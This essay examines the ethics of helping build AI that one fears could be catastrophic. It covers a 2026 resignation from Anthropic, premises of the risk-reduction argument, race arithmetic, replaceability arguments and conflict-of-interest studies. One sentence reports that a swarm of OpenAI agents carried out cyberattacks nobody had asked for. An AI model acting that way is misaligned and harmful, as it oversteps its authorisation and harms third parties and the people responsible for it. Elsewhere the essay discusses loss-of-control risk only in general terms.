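# Moral complicity in building technology its makers believe could be catastrophic

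## The argument for building what one fears

Some people help to build a technology that they believe could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a scale from millions of deaths to human extinction. They include some of the physicists who worked on the atomic and hydrogen bombs, some virologists who make a virus more transmissible in order to study it, and many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). Their usual defence is that someone will build the technology regardless, and that the world is safer if they take part. Whether the defence succeeds depends partly on probabilities and partly on the ethics of complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong committed mainly by others or jointly with them.

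In September 2026 insiders began to argue about this in public. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Coxon, who was 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of making a model, mostly at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. He called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also denied that private companies should be making such a decision alone.

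Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well and carried on, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). In a post reproduced in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he gave the Anthropic staff's reason: "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves".

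Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there, replied that Coxon was correct. (Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its makers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at the company and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried. According to Marks, companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

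Commercial pressure explains why a company continues work it fears, but hardly anyone would use it to justify risking human extinction. Fear of a worse rival might justify that risk. This fear is central to the risk-reduction argument, which holds that one may build a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway and one's own part lowers the total chance of disaster.

### The premises and the objections they invite

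The argument runs as follows.

1. The technology may cause a catastrophe.
2. Others will build it whether or not we do.
3. If we take part, the total chance of catastrophe is lower than if we stay out.
4. One may do what lowers the total chance of catastrophe.

The conclusion of the argument is that we may take part in building the technology. "We" can mean a company, a team or a single researcher, and the argument may hold for one but not another.

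Coxon and the colleagues who answered him agree on premise 1 but disagree about the other three. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept premise 1 too, since he told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Outside the labs, premise 1 is still in dispute. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can become superintelligent on their own. He worries about a narrow class of these agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few checks. He thinks the companies could stop working on them with almost no loss of revenue. That would not address premise 2, since a rival could still build them. It has also become harder to argue, since he wrote, that these systems will remain limited. Landymore (2026),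 in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, notes that an AI has written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics, though the ability to prove theorems is still some way from the ability to cause extinction.

Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate rather than a measurement, but other researchers have given similar figures. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

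The risk-reduction argument also fails if disaster is nearly certain whoever builds the technology, because then no builder could do much to lower the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that the probability of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. The argument needs something like this to be true, and it also needs the danger to be serious.

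Amodei stated Premise 2 most plainly in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going because nobody could enforce a halt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation shapes the incentives that drive the race. He also observes that Amodei runs the company that is winning it. Karpf's point about regulation has more force against rivals under the same government than against a foreign state, which is where Amodei's version of the premise is strongest.

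Yet eight months after calling substantial slowing untenable, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Landymore reports that by the end of November Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is not long, and Amodei still calls a halt infeasible. But the events of 2026 have weakened the claim that nobody can slow AI development, which is separate from the claim that nobody can stop it. Premise 2 is also somewhat circular when several labs hold it at once, because each lab is one of the "others" whom its rivals cite as their reason for going on.

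Premise 3 is a comparison between two probabilities:

P(catastrophe | we take part) < P(catastrophe | we stay out)

This argument depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had a person or organisation acted otherwise. Nobody can observe that, so the obvious objection is that participants are guessing, perhaps in their own favour. If, to use invented figures, the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a certain lab and 18% with it, the lab has lowered the risk by two percentage points. But it is also a partner in an enterprise with an 18% chance of catastrophe, and the reduction in risk does not settle how much that should count against it.

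Premise 3 is also hard to reconcile with premise 2, which rests on replaceability, the claim that if one person refuses a task, someone else will do it about as well. If that were true of everything a lab did, the lab would make nothing better or worse by taking part. So the argument works only if the technology will arrive anyway and no replacement would match the lab in the respects that matter, such as caution.

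Amodei describes what Anthropic adds as a race to the top. A careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its practices attract recruits and customers, so rivals copy them. He asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in that practice. He argues that Anthropic could in this way make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He also concedes the main drawback, which is that the method works best for a company in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. To support premise 3, one would have to show that the copied precautions outweigh the added speed, and stories about recruits cannot show that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei asserts,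 more than he argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Someone could accept all of these forecasts and still reject premise 4, the moral one. Many philosophers distinguish doing from allowing, and think it worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent it. On that view, a lab that builds the fatal system acts worse than one that stands aside while someone else builds it, even if standing aside makes the disaster more likely. Others would ask whether the builder intends the harm, since under the doctrine of double effect a harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible when the same harm, intended as a means or an end, would not be. Another objection is that the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. Coxon's complaint about private companies is of this kind, since a lab might lower the total risk and still be making a decision it had no right to make. Finally,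 some hold that a person can do the right thing on balance and still be guilty of a wrong in doing it, which philosophers call having dirty hands.

### What participants have said

The fullest statement of the argument by someone acting on it comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In November 2025, ten months before Coxon resigned, he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude, and published his reasons. His account includes most of the objections a critic would raise. He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit chance of destroying the entire future of the human species, and that there is a serious chance Anthropic itself will cause this or play an important part in it.

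He also does not think that anyone, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find. It relied on either luck or getting weaker AI systems to solve the problem quickly, under commercial and geopolitical pressure, in a field where the worst mistakes allow no second try. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company go ahead given what is now known.

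Carlsmith does not think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI justify building it at the current level of risk. He thinks the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop superintelligence anyway, and he adds that people can abuse this reasoning, for instance when they simply want to take part. Premise 2 is therefore necessary, but he acknowledges that it is not enough. He also needs something like premise 3, which he believes without much confidence. Labs can do useful things that outsiders cannot easily do, such as studying the most capable models and giving credible warnings about them, and he judges that Anthropic's readiness to do these things outweighs its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the field when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he cautions that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead.

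He would prefer coordinated, enforceable restraint on everyone. Until that exists, he does not think Anthropic must shut down alone, partly because some rivals would continue regardless, but he can imagine a time when it should. He has ruled out the benefits as a justification, so he has little left to defend the company with if premise 3 turns out to be false.

The heads of the labs rely less on their rivals' conduct. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. Only the first comes from the risk-reduction argument. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. Premise 3 would then fail, because being careful could not make much difference.

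OpenAI's argument relies even more on the benefits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and point to science, medicine, new businesses and national security. They also want the labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. Faisal (2026) quotes that sentence in full in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman had already said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He was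 saying what should set the pace, whereas Marks, in the same month, was describing what actually sets it.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for urgent action in the "precious window before AGI arrives", in the words of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action' during 'precious window before*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work. Hassabis also backed Amodei's plan for a slowdown, saying that its details needed refining but the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports. By endorsing a slowdown, he concedes that the danger is real and that labs can influence the pace, but this doesn't settle whether the world is safer with Google DeepMind in the race.

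### The act, the person and the organisation

People who argue about these statements often confuse three questions: whether the act is permissible, whether the person who does it is to blame, and whether the organisation should exist at all. Answering one does not necessarily settle the others.

A researcher who joins a lab because of a careful, honest estimate that turns out to be false may do something wrong without deserving blame. Another who joins only for the salary but happens to make the lab safer deserves little credit, even if the world is better for the decision. Blame depends a good deal on what the person believed and intended. The most serious charge short of intending harm is usually recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who publishes a 10% estimate of the chance of human extinction can hardly claim to be unaware of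 the risk, so the dispute has to be about whether taking it was justified.

The timing of a judgement also matters. An ex ante judgement is based only on what the person could know when choosing, while an ex post judgement is also based on what happened afterwards. Two people who made the same choice for the same reasons may be judged very differently ex post. Philosophers use the term moral luck for cases like this, where people are judged better or worse because of things outside their control.

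Amodei's comparison between a world with Anthropic and a world without it bears on whether Anthropic should exist, but does not settle whether a particular recruit should join. Carlsmith makes this point about his own case. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, but says his decision does not depend on this, because he knows people doing safety work inside institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there. He says a new employee by default strengthens whatever the organisation is already doing, except when their own work pushes the other way. A lab can also do good overall while a particular job in it only speeds up development. Coxon's work made models more capable and Hubinger's is about keeping them under control, so someone could judge the two jobs differently while holding a single view of Anthropic.

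All of this concerns people who accept premise 1. An engineer who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible does not need the risk-reduction argument, and may work at a frontier lab simply because the job is interesting and well paid. That engineer may still have been negligent in forming the belief, either by lacking good grounds for it or by not looking into it because the answer might be inconvenient. Coxon's charge against OpenAI's staff, that they had not taken in the stakes, is closer to this kind of negligence, whereas he accused Anthropic's staff of knowing the stakes and continuing.

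## Estimating what one's participation changes

Someone who accepts that the danger is real and relies on premise 3 needs to estimate what their participation changes. It helps to break the comparison into parts and see which ones decide the answer.

### A lab in a race

Take an invented example. Several companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the chance of disaster depends on which of them gets there first. Without a certain careful lab, the chance is 20%. If the lab enters, it has a 25% chance of being first, and its precautions would then bring the risk down to 12%. In the other 75% of cases a rival is first and the risk is still 20%. The total is

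0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.18, or 18%.

By entering, the lab lowers the total risk by two percentage points. It also takes on a 3% chance (0.25 × 0.12) of causing the disaster itself, which it could have avoided by staying out. Both the reduction in risk and the lab's chance of causing the disaster grow as the lab becomes more likely to be first. With an even chance of being first, it would lower the total risk to 16% and have a 6% chance of causing the disaster.

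The calculation so far assumes that the rivals carry on as before. Suppose instead that the new competitor makes them hurry, and their risk rises to 23%. The total becomes 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.23, or 20.25%, so the lab has made the world slightly more dangerous even though it is far more careful than anyone else. The lab breaks even when 0.03 + 0.75x = 0.20, where x is the rivals' risk, so x is about 22.7%. A lab that starts out eight points safer than its rivals therefore increases the total risk if it raises theirs by more than about 2.7 points.

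More generally, let *p* be the risk without the lab, *q* the lab's chance of being first and *r* the risk if it is. Entry lowers the total as long as the rivals' risk rises by less than

*q*(*p* − *r*) / (1 − *q*).

If the lab's chance of being first is 10% rather than 25%, this margin shrinks to 0.9 points. If the lab has underestimated its own risk and the true figure is 16%, the margin is 1.3 points. The overall level of danger enters the formula only through the difference *p* − *r*, so a lab does not have to know whether the danger is 5% or 50%, as long as it knows how much safer it is than its rivals and how they will react.

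The rivals' reaction matters most in this example. A one-point change in their risk moves the total by 0.75 points, while a one-point change in the lab's own risk moves it by 0.25. The case for Anthropic therefore depends a good deal on Amodei's race to the top. If the rivals copied enough precautions to lower their risk to 19%, the total would fall to 17.25%.

The example also assumes that only the first company matters. If each company could cause a disaster independently, a lab with a 12% risk that entered a field with one rival at 20% would raise the total risk to almost 30% (1 − 0.88 × 0.80), even though it was more careful than the rival. The 20% figure for the world without the lab also depends on what its people would have done instead, as Carlsmith cautions. If its safety researchers would have joined the rivals and brought their risk down to 18%, the lab's existence has not reduced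 the overall risk.

### Finding the numbers

The lab's chance of being first is the easiest input to estimate, since outsiders can compare test scores, computing power and release dates, though another lab may take the lead before the decisive moment. The difference in care between labs is harder to estimate. That would require comparable records from every company of how often its models misbehave, how it responds, and whether it has ever given up revenue to fix a problem, and companies keep much of this private. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, argued in a 2023 review of jobs at AI labs that a careful leading lab could be a huge force for good, but it would not recommend one lab over another because outsiders could hardly tell which were careful enough. Even complete records would only describe small failures, and nobody knows how the rate of small failures relates to the chance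 of a catastrophe that has never happened.

There is little evidence for the 20% baseline except expert opinion, which is inconsistent. In the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical estimate was twice as high for disasters caused by losing control of AI as for AI disasters in general, even though the general category includes disasters caused by losing control.

Measuring how rivals react to a lab would require observing the same years without it. Comparing the rivals' release dates before and after the lab appeared would not isolate its effect, because investment and computing power also changed over that period. Researchers have therefore turned to models and games. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In the model, each lab races harder when there are more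 labs, which supports the worry about new labs joining the race. But a single lab that holds back does not slow the race, because the others still gain as much from speeding up. The model therefore gives a reason not to found another lab, but little reason for an existing lab to slow down alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people's choices between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind depend on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race. It found that falling behind drives players to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a careful lab puts the most pressure on its rivals to be unsafe when it overtakes them, which is also when its own caution matters most. A game can show the direction of this effect, but not whether a real rival's risk would rise to 21% or to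 23%.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that haste would raise the risk because safety researchers need time to study systems of a given ability before more capable ones arrive, and a race shortens that time at every level. The careful lab has less time too, so it may not manage to keep its own risk at 12%. If the race raised its risk to 14% and its rivals' to 22%, the overall risk would be back at 20%.

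When the gain is two points and the break-even margin is less than three, none of this evidence is precise enough to establish or refute premise 3 for a particular lab. A lab with a large and demonstrable lead in safety would have a much stronger case than the one in the example.

### One employee among many

When someone turns down a job at a frontier lab, the lab usually hires the runner-up instead. The effect of taking the job is therefore the difference between the two people's work at the lab, plus the difference between what each would have done elsewhere. If the runner-up is just as good, only the second difference remains.

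The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His main case is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard could offer the same excuse, and most people would not take it seriously. Yet he thinks anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

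Glover first separates the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes very little. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have scruples, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor has caused a fraction of it. He treats an election differently, because one vote more or less usually leaves the result unchanged.

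An engineer whose work brings a dangerous system forward by an hour is more like a bandit than a voter. Suppose the lab in the example has 2,000 staff. If it lowers the chance of human extinction by two percentage points, the average employee's share is a thousandth of a point, or 80,000 expected lives saved in a population of eight billion. If the rivals hurry and the lab instead raises the risk by a quarter of a point, the same employee's share is 10,000 expected deaths.

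This is the arithmetic behind Carlsmith's remark that an employee first of all multiplies whatever the employer is doing. It is only an approximation, because shares are averages. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) argues that when the average contribution differs from what one more person adds, what one more person adds is what counts. A lab's two-thousandth engineer may add almost nothing, while the only person who can find a certain flaw may matter more than a whole department.

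Glover, drawing on an argument by the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the common reply to his scientist, which is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The scientist proposes to take a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take, and if everyone did exactly that, the result would be no worse. Reaching a different verdict requires ignoring how other people will behave, which can be disastrous. For example, a state that disarmed because it would be good if all states did so might be destroyed by one that did not.

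Glover puts more trust in side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can look for useful research, whereas the candidate who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. A refusal on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job to do it slowly has to keep up a deception for years, which may affect the rest of their life. But Glover admits that side effects are not always reason enough to refuse. They may not be for a scientist with no influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work, whose position is much like that of George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example.

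Side effects matter most when each one causes more of the same. Glover calls these cases spirals and gives the example of a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and so leads to further sales. Resignations could work like this. OpenAI or Anthropic could replace Coxon with another pretraining researcher, but that would not undo the public statements that Hubinger and Marks made in reply to him. Nobody knows yet whether those statements led anyone else to leave or slowed anything down. Glover observes that it is usually hard to tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will grow.

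In its review, 80,000 Hours judged that Coxon's old line of work, making models more capable, was probably harmful overall because it leaves less time to deal with the risks. It made exceptions for many junior roles and for some kinds of research that also help safety, and it advised people to avoid making the training of very large models more efficient unless they felt very confident about the lab. It had also asked 22 well-informed people whether those who want to prevent a catastrophe should be open to such jobs. Eleven replied, and they disagreed with one another.

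An Anthropic capabilities researcher said in an online discussion that doing this work at Anthropic reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but gave about a 25% chance that it was a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. (The same researcher thought that capabilities work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world.) A 75% chance of being right is not enough to justify the job, because the size of the possible harm also matters. If the work has a 75% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 25% chance of raising it by three times as much, the expected benefit is zero. The word "immensely" suggests that the harm could be larger than that.

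Some of the evidence an employee needs exists, but mostly inside the companies. Recruiters know how long a post stays vacant, how close the runner-up came and whether the company would cancel the project if it could not fill the post. A candidate can ask about this before accepting. It is harder to find out what the runner-up would otherwise have done and how much one more person's work adds.

### When every builder cites the others

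Glover's scientist is replaceable because other scientists are willing to do the job, and each of them can also claim to be replaceable. Kagan (2011) describes the general puzzle, in which the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference.

Labs can get into a similar position even if all of them want to prevent a disaster. Suppose that there are only two labs, and that each has some precautions which the other will copy if both are building. These invented figures give the chance of disaster:

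| | Lab B builds | Lab B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A builds** | 18% | 20% |
| **Lab A stops** | 20% | 2% |

If lab A expects lab B to build, it lowers the risk by building too, and lab B can reason the same way about lab A. Both labs then build without greed or miscalculation, and the risk is 18%, when it would have been 2% if neither had built.

Parfit compares such positions to places on a map where higher ground stands for better outcomes. The two labs are on a lower peak, where either would go downhill by moving alone but both could reach a higher peak by moving together. He contrasts this with a flat valley, where one person's move changes nothing. A lab is in a flat valley if its rivals would do exactly the same work equally well. The world then loses nothing if the lab stops, and gains if enough others stop too. A lab that cares only about the outcome should therefore stop if there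 is any chance that enough others will, even though people usually offer complete replaceability as an excuse for building.

Parfit had argued in an earlier book that we sometimes have to judge acts by what a group does together. In the 1988 draft he withdraws this and says it is enough for each person to do what has the best expected result given the evidence. In cases like these, that means predicting what the others will do. With the figures in the table, lab A should stop if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that lab B will stop too. The threshold is low because the benefit if both labs stop is so large.

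If two parties want the same outcome and both know it, Parfit expects them to choose the best one because it is the obvious choice. They may fail if a believable joker has told each of them that the other will choose differently. Talk of an AI race could have the same effect even if no one is joking. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", although many Americans believe that the two countries are already in a race. If the paper is right, Americans who race because they think China is racing could cause the race they fear. The dispute over whether the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint on the hydrogen bomb shows that predictions about a rival's choices are hard to check even decades later.

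Some decision theorists would give lab A a further reason to stop. If lab B thinks about the problem in a similar way, the two decisions are correlated, so the reasoning that leads A to stop will probably lead B to stop too. Each lab should then choose as if it were choosing for everyone who reasons as it does. On this view, Anthropic should follow the policy it would want all the companies in the race to follow, which is to stay out of the race.

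Carlsmith considers this argument and rejects it as a reason for Anthropic to shut down alone. Some current and potential competitors profess beliefs and intentions that would lead them to go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their decisions are not correlated with Anthropic's in the relevant way, so Anthropic cannot influence them by choosing well. If the table included a third company that would build regardless, the risk when labs A and B both stop might be 20% or more instead of 2%, and stopping together would no longer help.

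The strength of this reply depends on how far behind the determined companies are. If they are a few weeks behind, they will take the lead if the others stop. If they are years behind, the labs whose decisions are correlated could gain years for safety research by stopping together, and Carlsmith does not claim that his reply gives them a reason not to. It also matters which companies are determined. By the end of November 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had all publicly supported a slower pace or some kind of limit, so the heads of three leading labs do not, by their own account, intend to go ahead whatever the others do. Such statements are easy to make, but because of them each lab will find it harder to cite the other two as its reason for continuing at full speed.

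*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* suggests that labs could gain a lot by acting together. In its model, three racing labs get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, but under a common rule they take 69 months. These durations depend on the model's assumptions. Still, a lab that wanted to make its intentions clear to its rivals could publish the conditions under which it would stop if they stopped too, and let outsiders check whether it had kept its word.

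## Whether money, status and colleagues distort the estimate

Most people who know enough to estimate how a frontier lab changes the risk of catastrophe are employed by one. They see unreleased models and hear internal arguments about safety. They also have a salary, shares, a respected position and friends at the company, and they might lose them all if they concluded that the company does harm.

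Even a small distortion could matter, because the verdict on the careful lab depended on a difference of a point or two in how rivals react. The available evidence is not precise enough to settle that difference, so an insider can choose the more comfortable figure without noticing.

### Evidence from lawsuits, coin jars and drug trials

People skew estimates in their own favor even when they have little to gain. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments built around a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Two participants, randomly assigned to be plaintiff and defendant, read the same case file and predicted how much a judge had awarded the plaintiff based on that file. On average, the plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as the defendants'. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the gap to each side giving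 more weight to the facts that suited it.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to test a remedy for the bias. The participants were 98 business students in 49 pairs. The plaintiff was suing for $100,000, and the judge awarded $30,560, but the students did not know this. Predicting the award accurately earned them money or credit towards their grade, so they had a reason to be honest with themselves. Each pair then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took.

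In the ordinary pairs, the plaintiff's prediction was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Among the pairs who had to write down the weaknesses of their own case before predicting, the average gap was $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had not worked in an earlier experiment. Participants who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. Experience may not help much either, since Babcock and colleagues cite signs of the same bias in trial lawyers and in negotiators of teachers' contracts.

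Unlike these students, a lab employee chose a side and has thought about the question for much longer. But the employee also has far more at stake than a course grade, and will never learn from a judge's award that the prediction was wrong.

The bargaining experiments measured what people believed, whereas *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied what people with a conflict of interest tell others, and whether disclosing the conflict helps. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail. The 147 student participants were either advisers, who could examine jars of coins closely, or estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Each estimator read an adviser's written suggestion and then guessed the jar's value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was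 accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| How the adviser was paid | Adviser's private estimate | Advice given | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $15.62 | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| For a high guess, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $6.69 |

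Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more once they knew of the conflict, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, or may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. The advisers' private estimates, which they were also paid to get right, differed so little between the groups that chance could explain the difference, so most of the distortion was in what they told the estimators.

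Nearly everyone in this experiment undervalued the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second study avoided that problem by asking 261 people about houses that had sold for an average of about $190,000. The average advice was about $204,000 from advisers paid for accuracy, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict of interest and $255,000 from those who had to disclose their conflict.

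Disclosure worked better in later experiments when listeners could find out that an adviser had misled them and punish the adviser. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. A doctor with ties to a drug company usually believes the drug is right for the patient, and nobody can easily show otherwise. The same is true of an AI researcher who says their lab makes the world safer.

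Drug research gives some evidence of how professionals' judgment changes when large sums are at stake. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion that favoured the sponsor's product. For example, if 60% of the other studies were favourable, about 80% of the sponsored ones would be. The review rates the evidence for this figure as low quality. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and the review rates that evidence as moderate quality.

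The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and they were better at concealing from participants and researchers who was receiving which treatment. Companies may pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would produce more good results without bias. But that would not explain why, as the review also found, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies did. The sponsors' interest seems to have affected how researchers interpreted their data, and an estimate of a lab's effect on the world is almost entirely interpretation.

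### Shares in the company one is judging

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, he wrote that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see his shares lose value. A reader asked why he was comfortable taking shares at all, arguing that someone who evaluates Claude's character should not stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that further training or deployment is unsafe.

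An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that the shares hardly affected their decisions. The employee could not recall ever thinking about the shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them, so not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. The bargaining experiments support this answer, since participants who had been told about the bias still did not see it in themselves.

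The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical, then listed influences that seemed much stronger than shares: a social circle, a stable and high-status job, the fear of saying something wrong or hurting people's feelings, and the attraction of being in the know. Someone else thought that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something may well distort judgement more than equity does, and concluded that staff should both refuse the shares and plan explicitly for the social pressure. That seems right, because the influence of friends is much harder to give up than shares.

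One participant pointed out that shares can also make a warning more persuasive. An employee who urges colleagues to stop a project can say that they will all lose money together. This works less well outside the company, because many people suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, and a speaker with no shares is easier to believe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Shares might bias a safety evaluation, and might also lead someone who sees the danger clearly to put their own money first. He said that refusing them would do much to solve the problem, although a salary can have similar effects. But he was not willing to turn the money down casually, citing donations, security, freedom in later career choices, the ability to fund his own projects, and help for his family and perhaps children. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and reconsider as his role and influence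 changed.

He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If safety staff alone gave up their shares and received nothing in return, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable. Some good researchers who care about both safety and pay would then choose to work on capabilities instead.

A year later the sums were much larger. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Cameron (2026) calculates from the company's filing that employees held options and other share awards worth over $270 billion at that day's closing price. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the average holding was around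 $50 million, though most people held far less. Cameron quotes an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million. If a decision to withhold a model cut the share price by a fifth, someone with $10 million in shares would lose $2 million.

Many of them intend to give much of it away. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and the company matches employees' donations of shares up to three to one. In the discussion under Carlsmith's post, one employee described a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most the match would cover. The founders' pledge is weaker because it is voluntary and revocable, according to the filing reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

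A pledge reduces what the donor personally stands to gain, but the donor still has a reason to want a high share price. Four weeks after Sataua's article, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the same pledge at $112 billion. A founder considering a halt would have to weigh it against tens of billions of dollars for good causes, and may find it easier to rationalise continuing for their sake than for personal gain.

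Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he resigned two months before his options would have vested and become his to keep. This is good evidence that he meant what he said about the danger, but it does not show that he was right, and colleagues who weighed the same facts and stayed may be just as sincere.

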